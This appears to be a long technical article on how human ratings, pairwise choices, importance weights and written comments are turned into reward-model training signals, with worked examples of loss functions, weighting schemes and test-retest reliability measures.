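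A safer method is to compare only scores from the same person. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had each scientist score five research hypotheses and formed pairs only within each scientist's set. A strict scientist marks down both hypotheses in a pair, so strictness cancels out. The study also dropped ties because this made its reward models more accurate. The best model still predicted the scientists' preferences only about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so strictness was not the only obstacle. The method also needs several scores per person for comparable items, and like standardizing, it discards how high or low a person's scores were overall.

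*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that raw scores can help identify the better answer even when each person has scored only one of the two and nobody knows how the reviewers' scales differ. In the table, if a coin decides who gets which answer, B leads by 4 to 3 half the time, and A leads by 5 to 2 the other half. Someone who always trusts the higher score is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the correct lead is 3 points and the false one is 1 point, so someone who puts more trust in large leads will do better than chance. This works for any two raters who would each score A above B, because the two possible leads for A, here −1 and 3, always add up to a positive number.

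### What each loss function assumes

Training turns each human judgment into a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the reward model's scores better fit the judgment. The choice of loss determines what a step on the rater's scale means. In the formulas below, r is the reward model's score for an answer, and d is its score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one.

For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error, where s is the person's score:

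loss = (r − s)²

Squared-error loss treats the steps on the rating scale as equal. Predicting a 2 for an answer rated 3 adds 1 to the loss, and so does predicting a 4 for an answer rated 5, even if the rater sees the step from 4 to 5 as far smaller than the step from 2 to 3. An error of two points adds 4. The loss also treats one person's 4 as the same as another's, so differences between strict and lenient raters affect the reward model unless the developer corrects the scores first.

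For choices, the Bradley–Terry formula gives:

loss = −log σ(d)

A choice between two answers uses no scale points, so the loss does not depend on any assumed distance between points. But a single choice does not show how large the difference d between the two rewards should be. The loss keeps falling as d grows, whether the person found one answer slightly better or far better. The reward model can estimate a sensible value of d only from many choices involving similar answers.

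Developers who record the strength of a preference can add it to this loss. One way is to subtract a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

Another is to multiply the loss by m:

loss = −m log σ(d)

Suppose a rater calls an answer "much better", so that m is 3, and the reward model puts it 1 point ahead. Without a margin or weight, training would push the two scores apart with a force of 0.27. The margin raises this to 0.88 and the weight to 0.81. If the answer is already 3 points ahead, the force is still 0.50 with the margin but only 0.14 with the weight. Using the margin therefore means assuming that "much better" corresponds to a distance of at least 3 on the reward scale. The weight only makes the pair count three times, which makes sense if raters repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones.

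A soft label instead treats the stated strength as a probability p that the chosen answer is better:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

This loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p, so each probability implies a particular distance. The table uses margins that Meta tried for Llama 2 and one published set of probabilities, both as reported in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The last column follows from the formula.

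| Stated strength | Margin | Soft label | Distance implied by the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The margins are evenly spaced, but the soft labels put "significantly better" much further from "better" than "better" is from "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick all these numbers by hand, without explaining how people decide what to call "slightly better". They propose learning the distances from the data through ordinal regression, which uses cut points to divide the possible gaps between two answers' rewards into categories. If the cut points were 0.5 and 2, a gap of 1 would fall under "slightly better" and a gap of 3 under a stronger label. The cut points are learned together with the reward model. This method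 assumes only that the categories are in the right order. However, it uses the same cut points for everybody, so a rater who says "much better" freely still distorts the result.

In their tests, the learned cut points predicted raters' responses much better. The predicted strength was within one level of the recorded one for 72.5 percent of test pairs. When they trained reward models with the hand-set losses and added cut points afterwards, the best figure was 48.7 percent. The benefit for picking the better answer was less consistent. Across two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks, the most successful version of ordinal regression beat the best of the three hand-set methods in seven of 12 comparisons.

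Thumbs need yet another loss, since they are ratings with only two values. The simplest is binary classification:

loss = −log σ(r) for a thumbs up, and −log σ(−r) for a thumbs down

A two-point scale has no steps to compare, but the loss still assumes a shared dividing line, where a score of 0 means an even chance of a thumbs up, whoever the user is and whatever they asked. A user who gives a thumbs up to anything passable and one who reserves it for excellent answers have different lines, and the reward model ends up somewhere between them. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) lists as an algorithm for binary ratings, trains the language model directly on such labels without a reward model. Other losses allow for the chance that a recorded label is wrong.

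### Both formats on the same answers

Reward models trained on ratings used to be hard to compare with models trained on choices because the data also differed in prompts, answers and quality. NVIDIA solved this problem with HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators both rated and compared the same answers. They also recorded whether the preferred answer was slightly better, better or much better.

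Here the formats agreed far more closely than in the crowd-worker experiment. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness scores and the stated preference. Slight preferences mostly went with a difference of one point, and strong ones with three or four. The match was better partly because the same person scored both answers and chose between them in one sitting, and was unlikely to prefer the answer they had just scored lower. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, which removes outliers. And small mismatches lower a correlation only slightly, whereas Bansal and colleagues counted a tie in one format and a narrow win in the other as a full contradiction.

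The choices still added some information, including the consistent preferences, noted above, in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Conversely, in 7.4 percent of cases, the averaged choices showed no preference although the scores differed by a point or more. Wang and colleagues attribute these cases mostly to annotators whose opposing choices cancelled out.

Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. They may have favoured whichever answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The choice format probably didn't cause the difference, since annotators also gave the second answer the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3 percent versus 33.9 percent).

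Annotators agreed only moderately in their raw choices, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489. Cleaning raised this to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for HelpSteer2's cleaned helpfulness scores. Part of the increase came from removing hard cases. Wang and colleagues removed the 10 percent of pairs on which annotators were furthest apart. They also excluded the 22 percent whose average preference rounded to zero, which are the close calls on which people disagree most. That left 7,118 pairs.

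They then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on the 2,985 comparisons in RewardBench:

| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness, squared error | 93.0% |
| Choices, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Choices, with a margin | 91.5% |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then plain choices | 92.7% |
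| Ratings first, then choices with a margin | 93.0% |
| Ratings first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7% |

On a test of this size, chance alone can move a score by roughly half a point, so the difference between ratings and weighted choices is too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in it. Plain choices did worse because the loss ignored how strongly annotators said they preferred one answer. Combining the formats gave the best result, which rose to 94.1 percent when the researchers exaggerated the changes that the second stage of training had made to the model. This is only one dataset, and NVIDIA's paid annotators followed detailed guidelines, which probably made their ratings more comparable than those of ordinary users.

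Collecting choices directly seemed to matter for the Bradley–Terry loss. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues got weaker reward models when they trained on pairs derived from ratings instead. They suspect that people who score answers one at a time apply different expectations from people who compare them.

It is less clear whether better reward models led to better chatbots, because the main reinforcement learning results all come from the best reward model. Models trained using DPO with the plain, margin and weighted losses scored between 52.6 and 52.9 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Each score had an uncertainty of about 3 points, so using the strength of preferences made no detectable difference in that test.

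The evaluation format can also determine which training format performs better. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5 because human data would have been too expensive. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, and compared these answers with those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged the results by choosing, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the results, the large advantage of choices disappeared, with gains of 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for ratings. RewardBench also consists of comparisons, so it might favour models trained on choices, which makes the good result for NVIDIA's ratings more impressive.

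### What a choice leaves out

The strongest reason to collect choices is that raters don't need to share a scale, which matters most when many raters each judge only a few answers. Choices can also separate two answers that would both get a 4. A rater may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a contradiction that ratings can't produce, but this was rare among the painting experts, at 0.1 to 4.5 percent of the sets of three.

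The main information missing from a choice between two answers is whether either one is good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, takes an example from PRISM in which a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the second answer won. If the second answer had also been wrong but more polite, it might still have won, and the training data would look the same. HelpSteer2-Preference had an option to say that neither answer was valid, but Wang and colleagues excluded those judgments because the Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner. Rating each answer 0 would have taught a reward model that both were bad.

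The same difference appears in the trained reward models. A model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings gives scores that mostly fall between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. NVIDIA's best model, which finished its training on choices, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and these are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every bad answer from a dataset can therefore set a cut-off only with the first model.

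Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers also can't use choices to decide which improvements matter most. Suppose one model corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, while another improves the wording on two others. In choice data, the first has one win and the second has two. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on such choices can always find the model the developer would prefer. Trade-offs between prompts also occur in practice. When they followed 100 test examples through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the examples ended higher than it started.

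Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model can't reliably recover the strength of preferences from how often people choose each answer. Nearly everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, just as they would reject one with dangerous medical advice, so the model would treat fixing either problem as an equally large improvement. Most datasets also have only one choice per pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer.

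Ratings can show which of two improvements is larger. A score might rise from 1 to 5 when the medical advice is corrected and only from 4 to 5 when the wording improves. But as Whitfill and Slocum note, a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. They asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs, and trained the model so that the difference in reward matched the amount. Naming an amount took the raters only 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation but did not subtract the mean, because zero already meant that the replacement was worth nothing.

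Models trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than models trained on choices. This was a fairly easy test because only the first group had seen any amounts, but it shows that the answers were not just noise. The method still assumes that five dollars is worth five times as much as one, and nobody had to pay the amount they gave.

Many developers can collect both ratings and comparisons. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes evaluations in which annotators score each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then choose between them, with options for a tie and for a slight or strong preference. Distinguishing slight from strong preferences did not change how the models ranked, but it made annotators more confident in their judgments.

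Ratings may be needed for only a few items. Zhao and colleagues used the experts' choices to rank the paintings. To set the level of the scores, they used three to six paintings per group whose scores the experts had largely agreed on. They computed final scores from 1 to 5 with two statistical methods. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with these reference paintings and 0.28 points without them, although the methods ranked the paintings almost identically even without them.

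## Importance ratings and written comments

A rating of 2 out of 5 for a tax answer doesn't show whether the rater objected to a wrong figure, the tone or the length. Developers can find out by asking raters what matters to them, either in general or for a particular prompt. They can use the replies to decide how much weight each quality gets in the reward. NVIDIA's developers chose the weights themselves, giving correctness more weight than helpfulness.

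### Numbers, labels, rankings and comments

One option is to ask people to rate each quality of an answer separately. Before chatting with any model, PRISM's participants rated from 0 to 100, on a slider, how important it was that answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, used criteria written for each prompt. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to a contested question, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They then rated six supplied criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied criteria may have anchored people's responses.

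Rating importance with labels requires less precision than rating it with numbers. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, calls a criterion "critically important" if an answer is fundamentally flawed without it, "important" if it is a key feature of a strong answer but not essential, and "slightly important" if it is nice to have. A rater who can't decide whether to rate the importance of accuracy at 85 or 90 can probably still choose among these three labels.

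A ranking stops raters from calling everything very important. *WebCoderBench* (2026) had participants rank 24 qualities of a web application. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the first quality matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

In written comments, users can raise issues the developer didn't think to ask about, but someone has to interpret a comment before it can affect a score.

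### How labels become weights

Most methods combine the criteria in a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Importance labels have to be converted to numbers before they can serve as weights, and the choice of numbers can change which answer scores highest.

Suppose a rater says that stating the right rule is critically important in a tax answer, and that including a worked example and mentioning the filing deadline are each important. Answer A only states the right rule. Answer B gets the rule wrong but includes both the example and the deadline. MoReBench gives its three labels weights of 3, 2 and 1. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI systems on building financial spreadsheets, gives its four labels weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. The table applies the top two weights from each scale to these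 answers.

| Criterion | MoReBench weight | MBABench weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule (critically important) | 3 | 12 | yes | no |
| Worked example (important) | 2 | 5 | no | yes |
| Deadline (important) | 2 | 5 | no | yes |
| **Total with MoReBench weights** | | | 3 | **4** |
| **Total with MBABench weights** | | | **12** | 10 |

B wins with the first set of weights and A wins with the second, although the rater's labels are the same. Both sets are defensible. The weights in MBABench-2.0 are deliberately steep because a spreadsheet that fails an "ultra important" criterion is much less usable, while other failures only lower its quality.

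In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) weighted criteria by hand for training: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important" and 0.3 for "optional". With those weights, the wrong answer B would win again, by 1.4 to 1.0. They found that fixed sums "can be brittle", and got better results overall by showing an AI judge the labelled criteria and letting it choose a single score. However, developers can't inspect the weights when the judge scores this way.

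Another remedy is to stop minor criteria from making up for a failure on an essential one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Answer B would then score 0 however many examples it contained. This protects against the error in the table, but if even one criterion is wrongly labelled "essential", an otherwise good answer that fails it also scores 0.

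The choice of importance weights matters less when a developer averages over many tasks. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, recomputed its ranking of models with equal weights instead of 1, 3, 5 and 10. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.944, where 1 means identical. A single swap between neighbours in a ranking of nine models would produce that figure. The weights matter more in training, because the reward has to separate individual answers to the same prompt.

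When many people rate the same criterion, the developer must also decide how much weight to give the number of raters. Hitzig and colleagues multiplied a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12, and one that a single person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10. They also made a shorter version that kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt and weighted them equally. In a follow-up study with new answers, both versions picked the answer an individual preferred a little over 60 percent of the time and matched the crowd's combined ordering of two answers about 75 percent of the time. Exact weights seem to have been largely unnecessary here once good criteria were chosen.

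### Weights from rankings and comparisons

Rankings also have to be converted into weights. *WebCoderBench* used a Borda count, which gives points by position. If the rater ranks the right rule first, the worked example second and the deadline third, these criteria get 3, 2 and 1 points, and answers A and B tie at 3. The rank-order centroid method, which *The Quamoco Product Quality Modelling and Assessment Approach* (2016) applied to software quality, averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For three criteria, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so A scores higher than B.

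Some methods have raters supply the missing distances between criteria. *A multiple criteria nominal classification method in a web-based platform* (2019) describes one such method and demonstrates it on recruitment for the Portuguese Army. Raters order cards, one per criterion, by importance. They insert extra cards where they see a larger gap and say how many times more important the top criterion is than the bottom one. For example, if a rater orders three criteria, puts one extra card between the first and second, and answers "four times", equal steps give weights of 4, 2 and 1.

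Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested how well rankings predict choices in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. Their system, OPEN, learned people's news preferences by asking them to choose between pairs of options and using their choices to estimate a weight for each of ten features, such as whether an article discusses science. Participants also ranked the features, then made 15 choices between real New York Times articles.

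The participants' own rankings predicted their choices poorly, whether Handa and colleagues converted them to weights linearly or exponentially. OPEN's estimated weights did better, but their accuracy fell when the researchers reduced them to a ranking. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that a ranking doesn't show how much more one item matters than another, in addition to any lack of self-knowledge. Handa and colleagues remark that people typically find it much harder to specify weights than an order. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because participants were not asked for weights.

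*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives weights for the criteria from pairwise comparisons made by an AI model, GPT-4.1. For each prompt, the model decides which of two criteria is more important, judging each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, the method treats the criteria as equal. Otherwise, the more important criterion should get α times the weight of the other, where α is a number the researchers choose. The comparisons form a matrix, and its principal eigenvector combines them into one set of weights. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them with access to its earlier reasons.

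In the tax example, the model might judge the right rule more important than each of the other two criteria, and judge those two equally important. With α = 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the answers tie. With α = 3, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and A scores higher. The method therefore still depends on a number someone picks, although Yang and colleagues found that average accuracy changed little once α was at least 2.

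Accuracy at picking the preferred answer was higher with the derived weights than with equal weights on all six benchmarks tested, using the same criteria and the same verdicts on whether each answer met them. It rose from 77.1 to 79.5 percent on one benchmark, for instance, and from 72.0 to 76.2 percent on another. When GPT-4.1 assigned numerical weights directly, accuracy was lower than with equal weights on two of the six. Training a small model with equal weights raised its win rate on a length-adjusted benchmark from 16.7 to 19.1 percent, while training with the derived weights raised it to 23.5 percent. These results don't show that people would give better weights with this method, and ten criteria would require 45 comparisons per prompt.

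### What people say matters and what they reward

All these conversions assume that stated priorities help predict which answers a person will like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this assumption with PRISM's data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. Their analysis covered 1,396 people who had stated their priorities and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

Most of the importance scores were near the top of the scale. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8. Only creativity, at 69.8, and reflecting the participant's own values, at 54.2, averaged below 75. When people rate nearly everything as important, it is hard to tell from the raw scores which qualities they would give up to get more of others.

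Chen and colleagues therefore standardized each person's scores across seven attributes, as developers sometimes do with each rater's ratings. Someone who gives 100, 100, 90, 90, 90, 80 and 80 then has the same profile as someone who gives 60, 60, 50, 50, 50, 40 and 40. The profile shows which attributes a person ranks highest, but not whether they care strongly about any of them. These analyses left out the 33 people who had given all seven attributes the same score, because they had no profile.

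Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt on 12 text features to find out what people rewarded. Seven features were meant to stand in for the attributes in the survey, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The other five, including length, formatting and refusals, had no counterpart in the survey. Length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher out of 100, with the other features held constant. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, refusal language with 2.14 fewer, and cautionary phrases with almost no difference (0.05). The five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins.

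People's stated priorities barely predicted how much weight they gave to the matching text features. For each standard deviation increase in stated importance, the weight rose by an average of 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Helpfulness was a partial exception, since people who gave it a higher raw importance score also rewarded relevance to the prompt somewhat more.

The match improved when Chen and colleagues replaced text features with other people's perceptions. For each model, they averaged how factual, safe or creative other participants had found its responses. People who put an attribute first tended to give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. When they tested both measures together, the average coefficient was 0.85 for perceptions and 0.00 for text features. General quality alone could not explain this result, because the link disappeared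 when they paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute.

Written comments gave better information about length. After each conversation, participants wrote a median of 25 words of feedback. Chen and colleagues used rules to search it for phrases such as "too long", excluding negated matches. They found that 7 percent of participants asked for shorter answers and 24 percent for longer ones. People who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation. This held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants weren't simply explaining ratings they had just given. Even among these people, the general preference for longer responses shifted only modestly.

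The comments had an advantage because the importance survey had no question about length. A slider labelled "short answers" might have worked as well as the comments did. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing direct questions about length and other visible properties.

Personal information hardly improved predictions of which of two responses a person would prefer. A model trained on everyone's ratings, without personal information, ordered 65.8 percent of new pairs correctly. Adding either comments from other conversations or the person's past liking for particular models raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from personal information. Only the interval for comments excluded zero, and Chen and colleagues did not correct it for the 12 comparisons they made. Adding the importance scores changed accuracy by between −0.23 and 0.02 points, depending on the method.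 A better model of everyone's ratings, also without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people valued length, so these small gains don't mean that everyone wants the same thing. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate one person's taste. The gain might be larger with hundreds of ratings per person.

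### Why stated priorities and ratings diverge

One explanation is that people may not know what drives their judgments. Psychologists have shown that people will even give reasons for choices they never made. But limited self-insight doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because the gap narrowed when researchers used participants' perceptions of the attributes, and people's requests about length did track their ratings. The participants also rated their reasons for each choice, and these ratings closely matched how they had perceived the response but were only weakly related to its measured features. Someone can sincerely report that they chose an answer because it was informative without noticing that its length made it seem so. Chen and colleagues can't say how much of the gap limited self-insight explains, because their estimates of what each individual rewards were too unreliable.

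A second explanation is that the survey and the text features measured different things. Cautionary phrases had essentially no relation to how safe people found a response, so a person can want safety and ignore those phrases without contradiction. A count of numbers and names had almost no relation to how factual people found a response, though longer responses seemed more factual. This explanation fits the improvement with perceptions best, but some of that improvement may come from averaging perceptions over many people, which leaves less random error than a feature of one text contains.

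Priorities can also depend on context. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and it also counted for more when the prompt was long. The penalty for refusal language was smaller on controversial subjects. A person may want a full discussion of abortion law but a one-line answer about a filing deadline, and a single slider position can't express both preferences.

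The explanations call for different remedies. If people lack insight, developers should rely on their ratings instead of their stated priorities. If the measures don't match, developers should ask about properties that they can also measure in the text. If priorities depend on context, developers should ask about each prompt separately, as *CoVal* did. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that asks people about abstract and concrete versions of the same quality before they rate answers that differ in it. Until someone runs it, the mismatch between measures is the best-supported explanation, but the other two remain possible.

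### Turning comments into training data

Before a comment can train a model, someone has to convert it into a label, a criterion or a better answer. Rules like those of Chen and colleagues are easy to run and anyone can inspect them, but they miss a lot. When an independent coder read a sample, about three quarters of the flagged requests for shorter or longer answers were real, but the rules had found only about a fifth of all such requests, missing indirect ones such as a wish for more examples.

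A language model can recognize more varied wording. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable criteria, such as "I like this", which left around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For the shorter version, they also used one to merge criteria that repeated the same idea. But the model's judgment about what is unclear or redundant then shapes the data too. Merging can also hide disagreement. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one participant wanted relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

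A model can also use comments as critiques to revise its answer. The original and the revision then form a training pair, with the revision preferred. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured how much this adds to plain choices between two answers. In a pilot, three annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and explained why. The researchers grouped these explanations into 39 reasons. Four new annotators could then tick reasons for each passage and add further comments. They also chose the better answer whenever they compared two. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote its own answers, fixing one disliked passage at a time.

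The fuller feedback took annotators 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9 percent longer than a choice alone. Four people then compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The model trained on stepwise revisions reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for the one trained on choices. Under the usual Elo formula, the revision-trained model would win about 73 percent of direct comparisons, but this estimate is rough because the 95 percent interval for the rating gap ran from 4 to 247 points. When the researchers cut the revisions to the same number of pairs as the choices, the rating was still 1620, so the larger number of pairs was not the main reason for the gap.

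The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the human comments. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test revisions based on the model's own criticism, which might have produced some of the same gain. They also did not compare comments with ratings of single answers.

Gunjal and colleagues trained two versions of a model on medical questions, using an AI judge's scores from 1 to 10 as rewards. For the first version, the judge saw only the question and the answer. For the second, it also saw criteria that people had written for that question. On a held-out set of medical conversations, the first version scored 23.9 percent and the second 34.8 percent, though the test favoured the second because it graded answers against the same kind of human-written criteria. Training with criteria that an AI model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well, at 35.9 percent, so the gain came from spelling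 out what a good answer should contain, regardless of whether a person or a model did so.

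## Whether raters repeat their own scores

Developers use ratings, choices and comments as if the person would respond the same way again. Researchers can check this with a retest, in which the same person judges the same output twice without seeing the first judgment. If the person's settled opinion hasn't changed, any difference between the two scores is random error. A retest can't detect systematic error, such as the extra points a rater always gives for neat headings.

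### Running a retest

The hardest decision is how long to wait. A rater who sees the tax answer again after five minutes may remember giving it a 4 and repeat the number without thinking, which makes the scores look more reliable than they are. After a year, the rater may know enough about taxes to find the answer too simple and give it a lower score. That is a real change of mind, but it looks like inconsistency in the retest. A delay of days or weeks, such as the one to three weeks in Preston and Colman's experiment, is a compromise.

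Researchers can also make the first judgment harder to remember by placing repeated items among many new ones, or by swapping the positions of the two answers in a pair. The instructions and the scale should stay the same, since changing either could also affect the scores. If researchers repeat only pairs with an obvious winner, raters will look more consistent than they are on ordinary pairs.

### Four measures of agreement

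Exact agreement is the share of outputs that get the same score both times. Suppose a user gives 20 answers a thumbs up or down on Monday and judges them again on Friday:

| | Friday: up | Friday: down |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday: up** | 14 | 2 |
| **Monday: down** | 2 | 2 |

The user repeats 16 of the 20 thumbs, so exact agreement is 80 percent. But this user gives a thumbs up to 80 percent of answers on both days, so many thumbs would match even if Friday's had nothing to do with Monday's. By chance, both would be up for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of answers and both down for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, which makes 68 percent in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

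κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the data. Only two of Monday's four thumbs down were still thumbs down on Friday, so a developer could not rely on a thumbs down to find bad answers.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when almost all judgments are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent of the pairs, yet kappa was 0, because their acceptance rates alone would produce that much agreement by chance. One rejection is too little evidence to tell whether the two would recognize the same faults, so it is best to report both percent agreement and kappa.

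For scores on a longer scale, the retest correlation shows whether outputs keep their relative positions. If a rater gives five answers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 on Monday and 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 on Friday, the correlation is 1, although every score has changed. An intraclass correlation (ICC) that measures whether the actual numbers match is lower. The variance between answers is 1.3 and the one-point drop adds 0.5, so the ICC is 1.3 / 1.8 = 0.72. The drop is harmless if the developer compares only scores from the same day, but it causes errors if the developer mixes Monday's scores for some answers with Friday's scores for others.

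The ICC also depends on how much the outputs differ. Suppose raters have a typical error of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the quality of the outputs also typically varies by 10 points, the ICC is 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5. If the outputs are a mixture of terrible and excellent, and their quality typically varies by 30 points, the ICC is 30² / (30² + 10²) = 0.9, even though the raters' typical error is the same.

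### Chatbot answers judged again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of this kind on chatbot answers. The study tested whether people prefer answers that draw on personal information. Participants supplied their own earlier ChatGPT queries and details about their lives. For each query, a model wrote one answer with access to nine stored facts about the person and another without them. The participant then picked the answer they would rather receive and rated it "much better" or "slightly better", or rated the two "about the same".

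Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0 percent). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9 percent) where they had first called the answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6 percent) where they had called it slightly better. The conditions favoured consistency in some ways, since people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

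The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15.3 percentage points, but the groups are small. If both had the same true rate of 68 percent, chance would typically separate them by

√(0.68 × 0.32 × (1/46 + 1/29)) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points. A gap of 15 points or more would therefore appear about one time in six even if strength made no difference. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −7 to 37 points. Even this is probably too narrow, because 75 judgments by ten people contain less information than 75 judgments by 75 people.

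The researchers nevertheless cited the low consistency of slight preferences as a reason to restrict their main analysis to strong ones, which left 291 of 673 preferences. People plausibly repeat strong preferences more often, but this retest is too small to establish this. A developer who follows the same rule discards more than half of the data for an uncertain gain in quality.

### What 68 percent agreement implies

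Two judgments can disagree even if only one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is not the error rate. Suppose the rater has a settled preference in every pair, and each recorded choice is the reverse of that preference with probability ε, the noise rate. The two choices match if both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or if both are wrong, which has probability ε²:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

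Setting this to 0.68 gives ε² − ε + 0.16 = 0, whose solutions are 0.2 and 0.8. A value of 0.8 would mean that people usually record the opposite of what they prefer, so 0.2 is the sensible estimate. It implies that one recorded choice in five is the reverse of the rater's settled preference. With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone allows a range from about 0.12 to 0.31.

The calculation assumes that errors on the two occasions are independent. If participants remembered a mistaken choice and repeated it, the true noise rate is higher than 0.2. It also assumes that nobody changed their mind in three days. If some participants did, the calculation counted their real changes as noise, and the true rate is lower than 0.2.

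Third, the formula assumes that every pair has the same noise rate. Suppose instead that people are certain about 36 percent of pairs and pick at random in the other 64 percent. They would repeat all their choices in the first group and half in the second, which again gives 36 + 32 = 68 percent. But the average noise rate would be 0.32, because half of the random picks are wrong. Whenever some pairs are harder than others, the formula underestimates the average noise rate.

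Ties push the estimate in the other direction. A participant who first preferred one answer and later chose "about the same" apparently counts as failing to repeat the choice, although they did not reverse it. The study doesn't give the number of such cases, but evidence from different raters suggests that it could be large. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63 percent of their disagreements were between a tie and a preference. If the same share applied to the 24 mismatches in the retest, about 15 would be changes between a tie and a preference, and nine would be reversals. Participants would then have repeated their choice in 51 of the 60 cases (85 percent) in which they picked a winner both times, which implies a noise rate of about 0.08.

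The noise rate also limits how well any model can predict recorded choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* presents a model that predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences and describes this as approaching the retest figure of 73.9 percent. But the retest compares two noisy choices, while a prediction is checked against only one. Agreement of 73.9 percent implies a noise rate of about 0.15, so a model that correctly predicted every settled preference would match about 85 percent of the recorded choices, which leaves more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

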